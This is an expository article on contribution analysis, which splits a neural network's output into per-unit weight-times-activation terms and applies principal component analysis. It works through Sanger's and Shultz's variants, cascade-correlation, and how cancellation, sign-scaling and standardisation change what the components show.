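# Contribution analysis: splitting neural network outputs into per-unit contributions and finding their principal components

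## Background: hidden units, weights and principal component analysis

Contribution analysis is a method for working out what the internal units of a trained neural network do. It first measures each unit's contribution, which is how much the unit adds to one of the network's outputs on each input. It then analyses the table of contributions with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique for summarising many correlated measurements with a few new ones. Dennis Sanger introduced the method in 1989 on a small version of NETtalk, a network that turns English text into speech. In the 1990s Thomas Shultz and colleagues extended it to networks with connections that skip layers, and researchers have since applied the idea to deep networks.

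### A network with one hidden layer

The networks of that period consist of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a numerical value called its activation. Input units get their activations from outside the network. For example, one input unit in a reading network might have activation 1 when the letter "t" is present and 0 otherwise. The activations of the output units are the network's answer. A layer of hidden units lies between the input and output units. Neither the input nor the desired output specifies the hidden units' activations, so training determines them. In a feed-forward network, activity flows only from input to output.

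Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that multiplies whatever passes along it. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of the field as it then stood, gives the usual rule for combining these products. If an output unit receives connections from *m* hidden units with activations a₁ to aₘ, through weights w₁ to wₘ, its total input is

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ

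The constant b is the bias. One can think of it as the weight from an extra unit that always has activation 1. The output unit then passes z through an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, usually the logistic function:

y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total input z of 0 gives an output y of 0.5, an input of 4 gives about 0.98, and raising the input from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. Because the curve flattens, there is no obvious way to divide y among the hidden units. Dividing z is much easier because it is the sum of one term per hidden unit plus the bias.

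Hidden units compute their activations from the input units by the same rule, with their own weights and biases. Training by backpropagation starts from small random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a set of example inputs.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis starts from a table of numbers in which each row is an input pattern and each column is a measured quantity, such as the activation of one hidden unit. With 80 columns, the patterns are points in an 80-dimensional space, which can't be plotted directly. Principal component analysis finds a few directions in that space along which the points are most spread out. The account below follows Jolliffe and Cadima's *Principal component analysis* (2016) and uses an invented example with two hidden units and four input patterns.

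| Input pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.42 | −0.14 |

Principal component analysis first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean, which is 0.5 for both units, so that only differences between patterns remain. It then computes the covariance matrix S, which has one row and one column per unit. The diagonal of S holds each unit's variance (0.133 for both), and the other cells hold the covariances, which are positive when two units tend to rise and fall together. Units 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.107, nearly as large as their variances, because they mostly agree.

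Now take any direction, written as a list of coefficients **v** whose squares sum to 1. The variance of the centred data along that direction is **v**ᵀS**v**. Maximising this quantity under the length constraint, with the usual Lagrange multiplier λ, leads to the equation

S**v** = λ**v**

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by **v**ᵀ shows that λ is also the variance along **v**. So the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first component, the direction of greatest spread. The second component is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as dimensions.

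In the example, the first component has coefficients (0.71, 0.71) and eigenvalue 0.240, and the second has coefficients (0.71, −0.71) and eigenvalue 0.027. The coefficients, called loadings, are the weights of the original columns in each component. Multiplying each of a pattern's centred values by the matching loading and adding the products gives the pattern's component score, which is its position along the component. Pattern A, for instance, scores 0.71 × 0.4 + 0.71 × 0.2, or about 0.42, on the first component. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the original columns, so dividing each eigenvalue by that total gives the component's share of the variance, here 90% and 10%. Reversing every sign in a component gives an equivalent component, and different software may return either version.

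After the components are computed, a person has to work out what each one means. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of nine measurements taken on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. The first component held 78.8% of the variance and all its loadings had the same sign, so it represented overall size. The second held 16.7%, with negative loadings on the three length measurements and positive loadings on the six for height and width, so it represented an aspect of shape. Two scores per tooth therefore preserved over 95% of the variation in the nine measurements, but results this neat are rare in neural networks.

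The analyst must also decide how many components to keep. One approach is to keep enough to reach a fixed share of the variance; Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common, if subjective, cut-off. The early work on contributions instead used the scree test, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell published in 1966. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, finds the bend where a steep fall becomes a long shallow slope, like the rubble (scree) at the foot of a cliff, and keeps the components before it. If the eigenvalues were 4.1, 2.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the analyst would keep two. When the curve is gentler, people can reasonably disagree about where the bend is.

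The other aid was varimax rotation. Components often have middling loadings on many columns at once, which makes them hard to describe. Rotation turns the axes within the space that the retained components span. The varimax rotation is the one that maximises the variance of the squared loadings on each axis, summed over the axes, so that each column tends to load heavily on one axis and lightly on the others. Applied to both components of the two-unit example, varimax turns the axes by 45 degrees and recovers the original units, with loadings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The total variance stays the same, but the split between the axes changes from 90% and 10% to 50% each. A rotated "first component" is therefore no longer the direction of greatest spread. Jolliffe and Cadima also warn that rotated components can look quite different when the analyst retains just one more of them, so the results depend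 heavily on the number chosen with the scree test.

In *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz and Elman first kept every component with an eigenvalue of at least 1.0. Because they worked from correlations, which amounts to giving every column a variance of 1, this rule discards any component that accounts for less variance than a single column. They then applied varimax rotation, used the scree test to drop weak components, and repeated the analysis and rotation with the smaller number of components.

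### Looking at weights

Before Sanger, people who wanted to know how a network had solved its task looked at either its weights or its hidden activations. Geoffrey Hinton pioneered diagrams of the weights, which could be very readable for a small, carefully designed network. The best-known example is a network that learned family relationships, which Hinton first described in 1986 in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. It received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and had to produce the person or people who fitted. The 24 people came from two families, one English and one Italian, with identical trees. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, the network got the remaining four right.

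All the information about the input person had to pass through six hidden units, and the diagram showed the weights into those units. Each weight was a rectangle with an area proportional to its magnitude, white for positive and black for negative. Each English person's weight was directly above that of their Italian counterpart. The diagram showed that one hidden unit had come to encode nationality, another generation, and another the branch of the family.

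These weights were easy to read largely because of the set-up. Each person had a separate input unit, and only one of those units was active at a time, so each weight directly reflected how that person pushed a hidden unit up or down. Hinton also made every weight tend to decay towards zero during training, so a weight stayed large only if it helped reduce the error. Weights that leave a hidden unit are harder to read because the unit's activation can vary between 0 and 1 from input to input.

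Size was another obstacle, since the full NETtalk had 18,629 connections, too many to read as individual rectangles. Worse, a second network trained on the same task would generally have different weights. Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, drew a network with six inputs and two hidden units that had learned to detect whether a string of inputs was symmetrical about its middle. The weights formed a hierarchy, in which one mirror-image pair of inputs had the strongest connections and the other pairs had progressively weaker ones. Each pair's position in the hierarchy depended on the random initial weights. All of these arrangements solve the problem, and a reader comparing two diagrams would have to work out that they show the same method.

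Hinton's survey suggests why networks trained on the same task normally end up with different weights. When a network has a few more units than its task requires, it typically has a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions. Training therefore seldom gets stuck, but a diagram of one network's weights shows only one of those solutions. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane give the complexity of such diagrams and their variation between networks as reasons for wanting another method.

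### Looking at activations

The alternative was to record what the hidden units did on many inputs and analyse the recordings statistically. Elman (1990) trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. The input code contained no information about a word's meaning or part of speech. Elman averaged the hidden activations for each of the 29 words over all its occurrences, then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. The tree separated verbs from nouns, then animate nouns from inanimate ones, then humans from animals.

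Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging could be misleading here. Hidden activations in this network also depend on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words, so their average activations could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered the individual occurrences. This produced the same tree, and no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch.

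Clustering shows which activation patterns are similar but gives only an indirect view of the space they lie in, so in 1991 Elman turned to principal component analysis. He used a new network with 70 hidden units, which had to process sentences such as "boys who boys chase chase boy", where the main verb must agree with a noun several words back. The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Along this component, the activations for sentences with "boy" and "boys" as subject stayed apart throughout the intervening clause and converged after the main verb, when the network no longer needed the information. This evidence is convincing, but Elman cautioned that the picture could be incomplete, because the analysis is linear and the next layer may combine the components in a nonlinear way.

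John Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* shows how activation analysis can mislead. The paper studies a reading network with 300 hidden units that pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, including irregular ones. But clustering the hidden activations for the letter "i" grouped the irregular word "give" with "gibe", and "pint" with "tint". Someone relying on these clusters would have predicted mistakes that the network did not make.

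Principal component analysis did little better. The first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but many exception words were still in the wrong place. This was partly because the variance was spread thinly, with 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% on the first three components, so any two-dimensional plot left out most of it. That can't fully explain the errors, because the cluster analysis had used all 300 dimensions and misplaced the same kind of word. Bullinaria argued that principal component analysis ignores the output weights and so treats all hidden units as equally important. When Bullinaria projected the same activations along the output weights for the two "i" sounds, the two groups separated cleanly. This was guaranteed, since that projection is the total input z (with the bias included), but it confirms that the activations contained the information and that the earlier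 plots had used the wrong directions.

### What each approach leaves out

The two approaches fail in opposite ways. Suppose the largest weight into an output unit is 6, and the hidden unit behind it has an activation of 0.02 on some input. That unit adds 0.12 to z. Another hidden unit with a weight of 1 and an activation of 0.9 adds 0.9, more than seven times as much. A weight diagram would draw the first connection six times as large as the second, and would not show on which inputs the first unit is nearly inactive.

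The two units in the table above illustrate the reverse case. Both range between 0.1 and 0.9, and the first component gives them equal loadings of 0.71. If the output unit has a weight of 4 from unit 1 and 0.05 from unit 2, then over the four patterns unit 1 changes z by up to 3.2 and unit 2 by at most 0.04. Unit 2 therefore has almost no effect on this output, however active it is. Swapping the two weights would not change the principal component analysis, because the covariance matrix is computed without them.

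None of this makes Elman's results wrong, since it is reasonable to use activations to study what the hidden layer represents. But explaining what produces a particular output also requires the weights. Shultz and Elman report that this was Sanger's argument for analysing the product of activations and weights.

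## Splitting an output into contributions and finding their main patterns

Sanger's 1989 paper analysed the product of a unit's activation and its outgoing weight, with one further factor. As Shultz and Elman report the definition, a contribution is the output weight, times the activation of the sending unit, times the sign of the output unit's target. The target is the correct value of that output on the current input pattern. For sending unit j, output unit k and input pattern i,

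sign-scaled contribution = sᵢₖ wⱼₖ aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the activation, wⱼₖ is the weight and sᵢₖ is +1 or −1. Networks trained by backpropagation commonly have targets of 0 and 1, so Sanger computed the sign as 2t − 1. Shultz and Elman's networks had targets of −0.5 and 0.5, for which 2t gives the same two values.

The sign makes a positive number mean "pushes towards the right answer". Here is an invented output unit with three hidden units behind it, on a pattern for which the correct output is 0:

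| Source | Weight | Activation | Weight × activation | Sign-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | −3.6 |
| Hidden unit 2 | −5 | 0.8 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hidden unit 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bias | −1 | 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The total input z is −0.9, so the logistic curve gives an output of about 0.29, on the correct side of 0.5. Hidden unit 2 and the bias contributed towards that answer, and hidden unit 1 contributed strongly against it.

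Without the sign, each contribution is wⱼₖaᵢⱼ, one of the terms that the network adds to the bias to get z, so the contributions and the bias sum exactly to z. All contributions are measured on the same scale as z, so units with large weights can be compared directly with units with large activations. With the sign, the total is sz (0.9 in the table), which is positive exactly when the output falls on the correct side of 0.5. The total then measures the margin by which the network is correct, but no longer shows which answer the network gave.

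Bullinaria gives a variant that takes the sign from z. A positive value then means "pushes towards the answer the network gives", so the two versions differ only when that answer is wrong. If the target in the table had been 1, Sanger's sign would have marked hidden unit 2 as harmful and Bullinaria's as helpful. Unlike Sanger's version, Bullinaria's works on inputs whose correct output is unknown.

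In *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) dropped the sign, which makes the algebra much simpler, and defined a contribution as the output weight times the sending unit's activation. From here on, "contribution" has this meaning unless preceded by "sign-scaled".

### Sanger's array and its slices

A network has one contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern, and Sanger arranged these in a three-dimensional array. Such arrays quickly become large. Bullinaria's reading network had 300 hidden units, 76 output units and 12,744 training patterns (one for each letter of each word), which makes about 290 million contributions. Principal component analysis also needs a two-dimensional table, so Sanger cut the array into slices and analysed each one separately.

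A slice for one output unit has a row for each input pattern and a column for each hidden unit. A component of this table is a set of hidden units whose contributions to that output vary together across the patterns. Shultz and Elman describe the result as information about distributed responsibilities because it shows how several hidden units together produce one output.

A slice for one hidden unit has a row for each pattern and a column for each output unit. It shows which outputs the hidden unit affects and on which patterns, which Shultz and Elman call the unit's local responsibilities.

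The sign matters far more in a hidden-unit slice than in an output-unit slice. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 3 to one output and 4 to another. Its plain contributions are 3a and 4a on every pattern, so all the points lie on a line. Principal component analysis can find only one component, with loadings (0.6, 0.8), which are the two weights divided by 5, the length of the weight vector. The scores are 5 times the unit's centred activation. The analysis therefore adds no information beyond the weights and activations, and the same is true for any number of outputs.

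If we now include the signs, and the unit has activation 1 on four patterns whose targets cover all four combinations for the two outputs, the sign-scaled contributions are (3, 4), (3, −4), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). This table has two components, with variances of 16 and 9. The hidden unit's activation is the same on all four patterns, so all of the variance comes from the targets. A component in a sign-scaled hidden-unit slice therefore describes where the unit's behaviour helps and where it hurts, which depends on both the unit and the task. That is a reasonable meaning for "responsibility", but it would be a mistake to read the component as something the unit computes.

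In an output-unit slice, all the contributions to one output on one pattern share the same target, so the sign multiplies a whole row. The table can have several components with or without the sign.

### One flattened matrix

Shultz and Elman needed a different arrangement because of how their networks grew. They used cascade-correlation, a learning algorithm by Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere. It starts with the input units connected directly to the outputs and adds hidden units one at a time, as needed. Each new hidden unit forms its own layer and receives connections from all the inputs and all the earlier hidden units. Every input and hidden unit also connects directly to each output. A connection that skips one or more layers is called a cross connection.

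In such a network, the hidden units' contributions and the bias no longer add up to z, because part of z comes directly from the inputs. Shultz and Elman therefore count every unit with a weight into an output, input or hidden, as a sending unit. They put the contributions in one table with a column for each output weight and a row for each input pattern (their paper prints the patterns as columns). This contribution matrix is Sanger's array flattened into two dimensions, with the input units added.

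The tables are small by present standards. Among other problems, Shultz and colleagues studied the comparison of sums and products with a third number, using networks with four input units, two outputs and seven or eight hidden units. With eight hidden units, the 12 sending units and two outputs give 24 columns, and the 200 training patterns give 200 rows. When a network has a single output, the flattened matrix is the output-unit slice with the inputs added.

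In a cross-connected network, a unit's contribution measures only its direct effect on the output. An input unit also changes z indirectly by changing the hidden units, but that effect appears in the hidden units' columns. Nothing is counted twice, so the sum is still exact. However, an input with a weight near zero into the output has near-zero contributions even if every hidden unit depends on it, so a column of small contributions is poor evidence that an input is unimportant.

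Shultz and colleagues argue that analysing the flattened matrix is more efficient than analysing every slice separately, which is clearly true. They also argue that its results are more valid because they characterise the whole network instead of small parts of it. Their experiments compare different ways of preparing the contributions but always use the flattened matrix, so they don't test this second claim. The algebra below gives some reason to doubt it when a network has several outputs.

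### How the weights enter the covariance matrix

Start with a single output, so that each sending unit has one weight and one column. The contribution of unit j is cⱼ = wⱼaⱼ. The weight is the same on every pattern, so it comes out of the covariance as a constant:

Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) = wᵢwⱼ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)

(In this formula i and j are both sending units.) Now let D be the diagonal matrix of weights, which has w₁, w₂ and so on along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix by D on the left scales its rows by the weights, and multiplying by D on the right scales its columns. All of the covariances together are therefore

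Cov(**c**) = D Cov(**a**) D

The two hidden units in the background section's table have output weights of 4 and 0.05. Multiplying their activations by these weights to get contributions changes the variances from 0.133 each to 2.133 and 0.0003, and reduces the covariance from 0.107 to 0.021. The first component's loadings, which were equal for the activations, become 1.00 and 0.01, and the component holds 99.99% of the variance. Swapping the two weights swaps the loadings. The loadings therefore reflect the units' difference in influence, which principal component analysis of activations does not show.

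The weights act like a change of measuring units, in which one column changes from metres to centimetres while its neighbour stays as it was. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that components of a covariance matrix change when the units of some variables change, unless every variable changes by the same factor. Translated to networks, contribution analysis departs from activation analysis only to the extent that the sizes of the weights differ. If all the weights into an output have the same size, the two analyses give the same component scores apart from a common factor. (Dividing each column by its standard deviation, as the correlation matrix does, also removes the sizes of the weights, a choice the next section takes up.)

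Because the contributions are centred, the analysis describes only what makes the output differ between patterns and omits constant contributions. For example, a hidden unit with an activation of 0.9 on every pattern and a weight of 4 adds 3.6 to every z, in effect acting as part of the bias. Its contribution is large but has no variance, so it cannot load on any component.

Centring also stops the components from depending on an arbitrary choice of activation range. If we redefine the hidden activations to run from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, and adjust the biases to keep every output the same, each column of contributions shifts by a constant and the covariance matrix doesn't change. With sign-scaled contributions, the shift is positive on some patterns and negative on others, so two networks with identical behaviour can have different components.

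### Several outputs at once

With several outputs, the flattened matrix has a block of columns for each sending unit, one column per output. All the columns in a block are the same activations multiplied by different weights, so adding outputs adds columns without adding dimensions. The arithmetic network has 24 columns but only 12 sending units, so at most 12 components can have any variance.

Let ℓⱼ be the length of unit j's outgoing weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared weights to all the outputs. Principal component analysis of the flattened contributions gives the same scores as multiplying each unit j's activation by ℓⱼ and then applying principal component analysis to the scaled activations.

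For any two patterns p and q, the inner product of their centred rows in the flattened matrix is found by multiplying the rows column by column and adding the products. Unit j's column for output k adds wⱼₖ² times the product of the unit's two centred activations. Over all the outputs, these terms add up to ℓⱼ² times that product. A table with one column per unit, holding ℓⱼaⱼ, gives the same sum, so the two tables agree on the inner product of every pair of patterns.

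These inner products determine the scores. Jolliffe and Cadima show this using the singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a matrix. For a centred table Y, the matrix YYᵀ contains the inner products of all pairs of rows. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as YᵀY, which is the covariance matrix before division by the number of patterns. The scores on each component are an eigenvector of YYᵀ multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Two tables with the same YYᵀ therefore have the same scores and shares of variance, except that a component's sign can be reversed and components with equal eigenvalues can be rotated among themselves.

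For example, the hidden unit with weights of 3 and 4 has ℓ = 5, as do units with weights of 5 and 0 or −4 and 3. Swapping one of these pairs of weights for another would change which outputs the unit drives and in which direction. The component scores would stay the same, and only the loadings would change. If the reduced table gives unit j a loading of vⱼ, its loading in the column for output k is vⱼwⱼₖ/ℓⱼ.

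Flattening may not always be an improvement, because the unrotated scores summarise the sending units, each weighted by its total outgoing strength, and don't reflect how that strength divides among the outputs. They suit questions about the sending units as a group. For a question about one output, a slice for that output uses only the relevant weights. Varimax chooses its axes from the loadings, so it can respond to differences that the unrotated scores miss. The result for unrotated scores also depends on leaving out the target signs, which can differ between outputs on the same pattern.

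### From components back to the output

A component's eigenvalue measures how much the contributions vary along it. Finding how much the output varies requires adding the contributions back together. Below, "output variance" means the variance of z, the total input before the sigmoid compresses it.

Suppose a pattern has a score of 2 on some component whose loadings are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.5 (rounded). The component then raises the first two contributions by 1.2 each above their means and lowers the third by 1.0. Its net effect on z is 1.4, which is the score multiplied by the sum of the loadings, 0.7. The same holds for every component and every pattern. Writing Rₘ for the sum of the loadings on component m, and using a bar for the mean over patterns,

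z − z̄ = R₁ × (score on component 1) + R₂ × (score on component 2) + …

Scores on different components are uncorrelated, and the variance of the scores on component m is its eigenvalue λₘ. The variances therefore add without any cross terms:

Var(z) = λ₁R₁² + λ₂R₂² + …

Each term is the output variance that one component explains. When the matrix covers several outputs, the same formula applies to each, with R summed over only that output's columns.

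The factor R² can greatly change how much output variance a component explains. The squares of a component's loadings add up to 1, but the loadings themselves can add up to anything from −√J to √J, where J is the number of sending units. The sum reaches these extremes when all the loadings are equal. With 16 sending units, a component with an eigenvalue of 1 can explain an output variance of anywhere from 0 to 16. The values of R² over the full set of components add up to J, so a larger R² for one component leaves less for the others.

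### When large contributions cancel

The following example has three hidden units and four input patterns. Units 1 and 2 are both active on patterns A and B, and unit 3 is active on A and C. Two networks share these activations and have biases of zero. The first has output weights of 3, 3 and 1, and the second has output weights of 3, −3 and 1.

| Pattern | Activations | Contributions, weights (3, 3, 1) | z | Contributions, weights (3, −3, 1) | z |
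|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3, −3, 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 3, −3, 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each activation has a variance of 0.25 if we divide by the number of patterns, 4. (The table in the background section divided by one less than the number of patterns. The choice scales every variance equally, so it doesn't change their shares of the total.) The contributions of units 1 and 2 each have a variance of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, and unit 3's has a variance of 0.25, for a total of 4.75. Unit 3 is uncorrelated with the other two.

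In the first network, units 1 and 2 have a covariance of 2.25. The first component has loadings of 0.71, 0.71 and 0 and an eigenvalue of 4.5, which is 94.7% of the variance among the contributions. Its loadings add up to √2, and the square of that sum is 2, so it explains 4.5 × 2 = 9 of the output variance. The second component is unit 3 alone, with an eigenvalue of 0.25, and explains the remaining 0.25. The total of 9.25 matches the variance calculated directly from the z column (7, 6, 1, 0).

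In the second network, the covariance is −2.25. The first component has loadings of 0.71, −0.71 and 0, and again has an eigenvalue of 4.5 and accounts for 94.7% of the variance among the contributions. But the loadings now add up to 0, so the component explains none of the output variance. Whenever unit 1 adds 3 to z, unit 2 subtracts 3. The output therefore follows unit 3 exactly, and all of the output variance, 0.25, comes from the component that accounts for only 5.3% of the variance among the contributions.

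| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of contribution variance | Output variance explained, weights (3, 3, 1) | Output variance explained, weights (3, −3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 94.7% | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A principal component can explain most of the variance among contributions and still have no effect on the output, so the variance it explains does not measure its influence.

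A plot of component scores would not reveal the problem, because the plot is the same for both networks. Patterns A and B lie together at one end of the first component, and C and D lie together at the other. This grouping matches the output of the first network, which is high for A and B and low for C and D, but not that of the second, where A and C share one output and B and D share the other. An analyst who kept only the first component, as a cut-off of 70% or even 90% of the variance would suggest, would describe both networks the same way and be wrong about the second.

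Reversing the sign of any weight reverses the signs in one column of the contribution matrix, which turns the cloud of points into its mirror image. The spread of the points stays the same, so the eigenvalues and scores depend on the sizes of the weights but not their signs. The signs determine whether two units reinforce or cancel each other, and that information is only in the loadings, which must be added up to find it.

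Sanger's sign doesn't stop contributions from cancelling either, because it multiplies all the contributions to an output on a given pattern by the same number.

Partial cancellation can also make a component's share of the variance among the contributions differ from its share of the output variance. With weights of 3, −2 and 1, the first component holds 92.9% of the variance among the contributions but explains only half of the output variance, because units 1 and 2 together add 1 to z on patterns A and B, the same amount that unit 3 adds on A and C.

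We also can't conclude that units 1 and 2 in the second network are useless. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only unit 2 would raise z by 3 on patterns A and B. The two units might also drive another output, where their effects don't cancel. The zero means only that the joint variation of these two units, on these patterns, does not change this output.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks rely on cancellation. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes Gorman and Sejnowski's analysis of a network that distinguished the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. They examined the products of the inputs and the weights into a hidden unit, which are calculated in the same way as Sanger's contributions but one layer earlier. The weights formed alternating positive and negative bands, which let the unit tell signals apart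 by cancellation. When a signal rose or decayed gradually, the positive and negative products cancelled and the unit stayed off. A rapid decay upset this balance and turned the unit on.

Bullinaria reports a more direct measurement, made with Nick Chater on a simple network model. They divided each contribution by the total of the contributions and the threshold (the bias with its sign reversed). A ratio above 1 means that the contribution is larger than the total, so everything else must add up to a push in the opposite direction. In the smallest networks that could do the task, every pattern had at least one such contribution. The number fell as the networks grew, reaching zero in those with more than about 150 hidden units. This shows that large opposing contributions are normal in small networks, the kind that early studies of contributions mostly used. Cancellation may still occur in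 big networks, since two groups of many small contributions can cancel without any one of them exceeding the total. Even when contributions oppose each other on single patterns, the largest component may not cancel across all of them.

Statisticians had found the same problem before Sanger in regression, which predicts a quantity from several measured variables. A common practice was to replace the variables with their principal components and discard those with little variance. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) collected cases in which this would have discarded useful predictors. One case concerned the height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport between 1966 and 1973. The surface temperature and the dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) tend to rise and fall together, so a component close to their sum has a large variance.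 Cloud height depends on humidity, and therefore on the difference between them. The last component was approximately that difference, and it was easily the most important predictor even though it held only 0.4% of the variance. In a monsoon study that Jolliffe also cites, the component with the smallest variance of the ten was the third most important predictor of the onset date.

Jolliffe concluded that such cases may be rather common and don't require obscure data. Some textbook authors had supposed otherwise, on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". The meteorologist has to estimate from data how each component relates to cloud height, but in a network the relation between a component and the output is already known. Every contribution enters z with a coefficient of exactly 1, so the relation is R, the sum of the component's loadings. Computing λR² for each component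 takes only one sum and two multiplications, and listing it beside the share of variance would have made the difference between the two networks above easy to see.

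## How preparing the contributions changes the result

Before running principal component analysis on a contribution matrix, the analyst must decide whether to multiply the contributions by the sign of the target, and whether to standardise them by rescaling every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Thomas Shultz and several co-authors made these decisions differently in three studies of the same problems. Shultz and Elman scaled by sign and standardised. Shultz and Oshima-Takane standardised without scaling by sign, and Shultz and colleagues then did neither. They thought the results became clearer each time, and simple algebra explains much of the difference.

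### Networks that grow

These studies all used networks trained with cascade-correlation. Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, designed the algorithm to avoid what they call the moving target problem. Backpropagation changes all the weights at once, so each hidden unit has to adapt to other units that are still changing.

Cascade-correlation first adjusts the direct connections from inputs to outputs until the error stops falling. If too much error remains, it trains a candidate hidden unit that doesn't yet connect to the outputs. The algorithm adjusts the candidate's incoming weights to maximise

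S = Σₖ | Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)(eᵢₖ − ēₖ) |

where vᵢ is the candidate's activation on pattern i, eᵢₖ is the remaining error at output k, and a bar again means an average over patterns. S is large when the candidate's activation rises and falls with the error, or does the exact opposite. The algorithm then freezes the candidate's incoming weights for good, connects it to every output, and retrains all the output weights, including those from the inputs. A unit that rises with the error at some output usually gets a negative weight to that output, which cancels part of the error. The cycle repeats until the error is small enough. In practice the algorithm trains a pool of candidates from different random starting weights and installs the best one.

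Fahlman and Lebiere's main test was the two-spirals problem, in which a network receives the x and y coordinates of a point and must report which of two interlocking spirals it lies on. Each spiral winds three times around the origin. All 100 of their networks solved the problem, with 12 to 19 hidden units and an average of 1,700 epochs (passes through the training patterns). The best earlier result with standard backpropagation took 20,000 epochs and used a network with connections that skipped layers.

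Cascading the hidden units, so that earlier ones feed into later ones, may not be essential. Prechelt (1996) compared six candidate-training algorithms on 42 datasets and found it slightly better not to cascade. Even without a cascade, direct connections from inputs to outputs make an analysis of hidden activations incomplete.

The order of training makes this problem worse. The direct connections solve as much of the task as they can before any hidden unit exists, and each hidden unit then learns from the remaining error. For example, Shultz and Elman trained networks to decide whether the sum of two integers was greater than, less than or equal to a third. An output unit already adds up its weighted inputs, so the direct connections alone can compute the sum and subtract the third number. Shultz and Elman found that the hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal, so someone who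 recorded only that unit would miss the addition.

Putting the inputs in the table along with the hidden units fixes this omission. The analyst could also fix it without contributions, by putting all the activations in one table. With standardised contributions, the two tables give the same answer.

### Why standardising removes the weights

The correlation between two columns is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. Multiplying an activation by a weight w multiplies its standard deviation by |w|. Using the covariance formula from the previous section, the correlation between two unscaled contributions to the same output is therefore

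Corr(cᵢ, cⱼ) = wᵢwⱼ Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) / (|wᵢ| sd(aᵢ) × |wⱼ| sd(aⱼ)) = ± Corr(aᵢ, aⱼ)

with a plus if the two weights have the same sign and a minus if they don't. The sizes of the weights cancel. The two hidden units in the background section, for example, have activations with a correlation of 0.80. With output weights of 4 and 0.05, their contributions also have a correlation of 0.80, and the analysis gives both units equal loadings, although the first has far more effect on the output.

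The signs of the weights don't affect the scores either, for the reason given in the previous section. Varimax uses squared loadings, so the signs don't affect the rotation. If the network has several outputs, each sending unit has several columns, but standardising makes them identical apart from sign.

Principal component analysis of standardised, unscaled contributions therefore gives the same scores as the same analysis of the standardised activations of all the sending units. Replacing each output weight with any other non-zero number would leave the plot unchanged, except that a whole axis might be reversed. Shultz and Oshima-Takane in effect carried out an activation analysis that included the inputs.

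Shultz and Elman's version also loses the sizes of the output weights, because each weight is still constant within its column. It keeps the sign of the target, which varies within a column. Their analysis therefore depended on the activations and the correct answers, not on how strongly each unit drove the output.

### What the target's sign does to the data

In an invented example, an output unit has a bias of 1 and receives input from one hidden unit that solves the task perfectly. The hidden unit has activation 1 when the target is positive and −1 when it is negative, and its output weight is 2.

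| Pattern | Target's sign | Hidden unit, unscaled | Hidden unit, sign-scaled | Bias, unscaled | Bias, sign-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | + | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | − | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| D | − | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The hidden unit pushes the output towards the right answer by the same amount on every pattern, so its sign-scaled contribution is constant and can't load on any component. The bias contains no information about the pattern, but its sign-scaled contribution is a copy of the correct answer. An analyst who used the sign-scaled contributions would therefore miss the unit that computes the answer and find a component made entirely of the bias that separates the answers perfectly.

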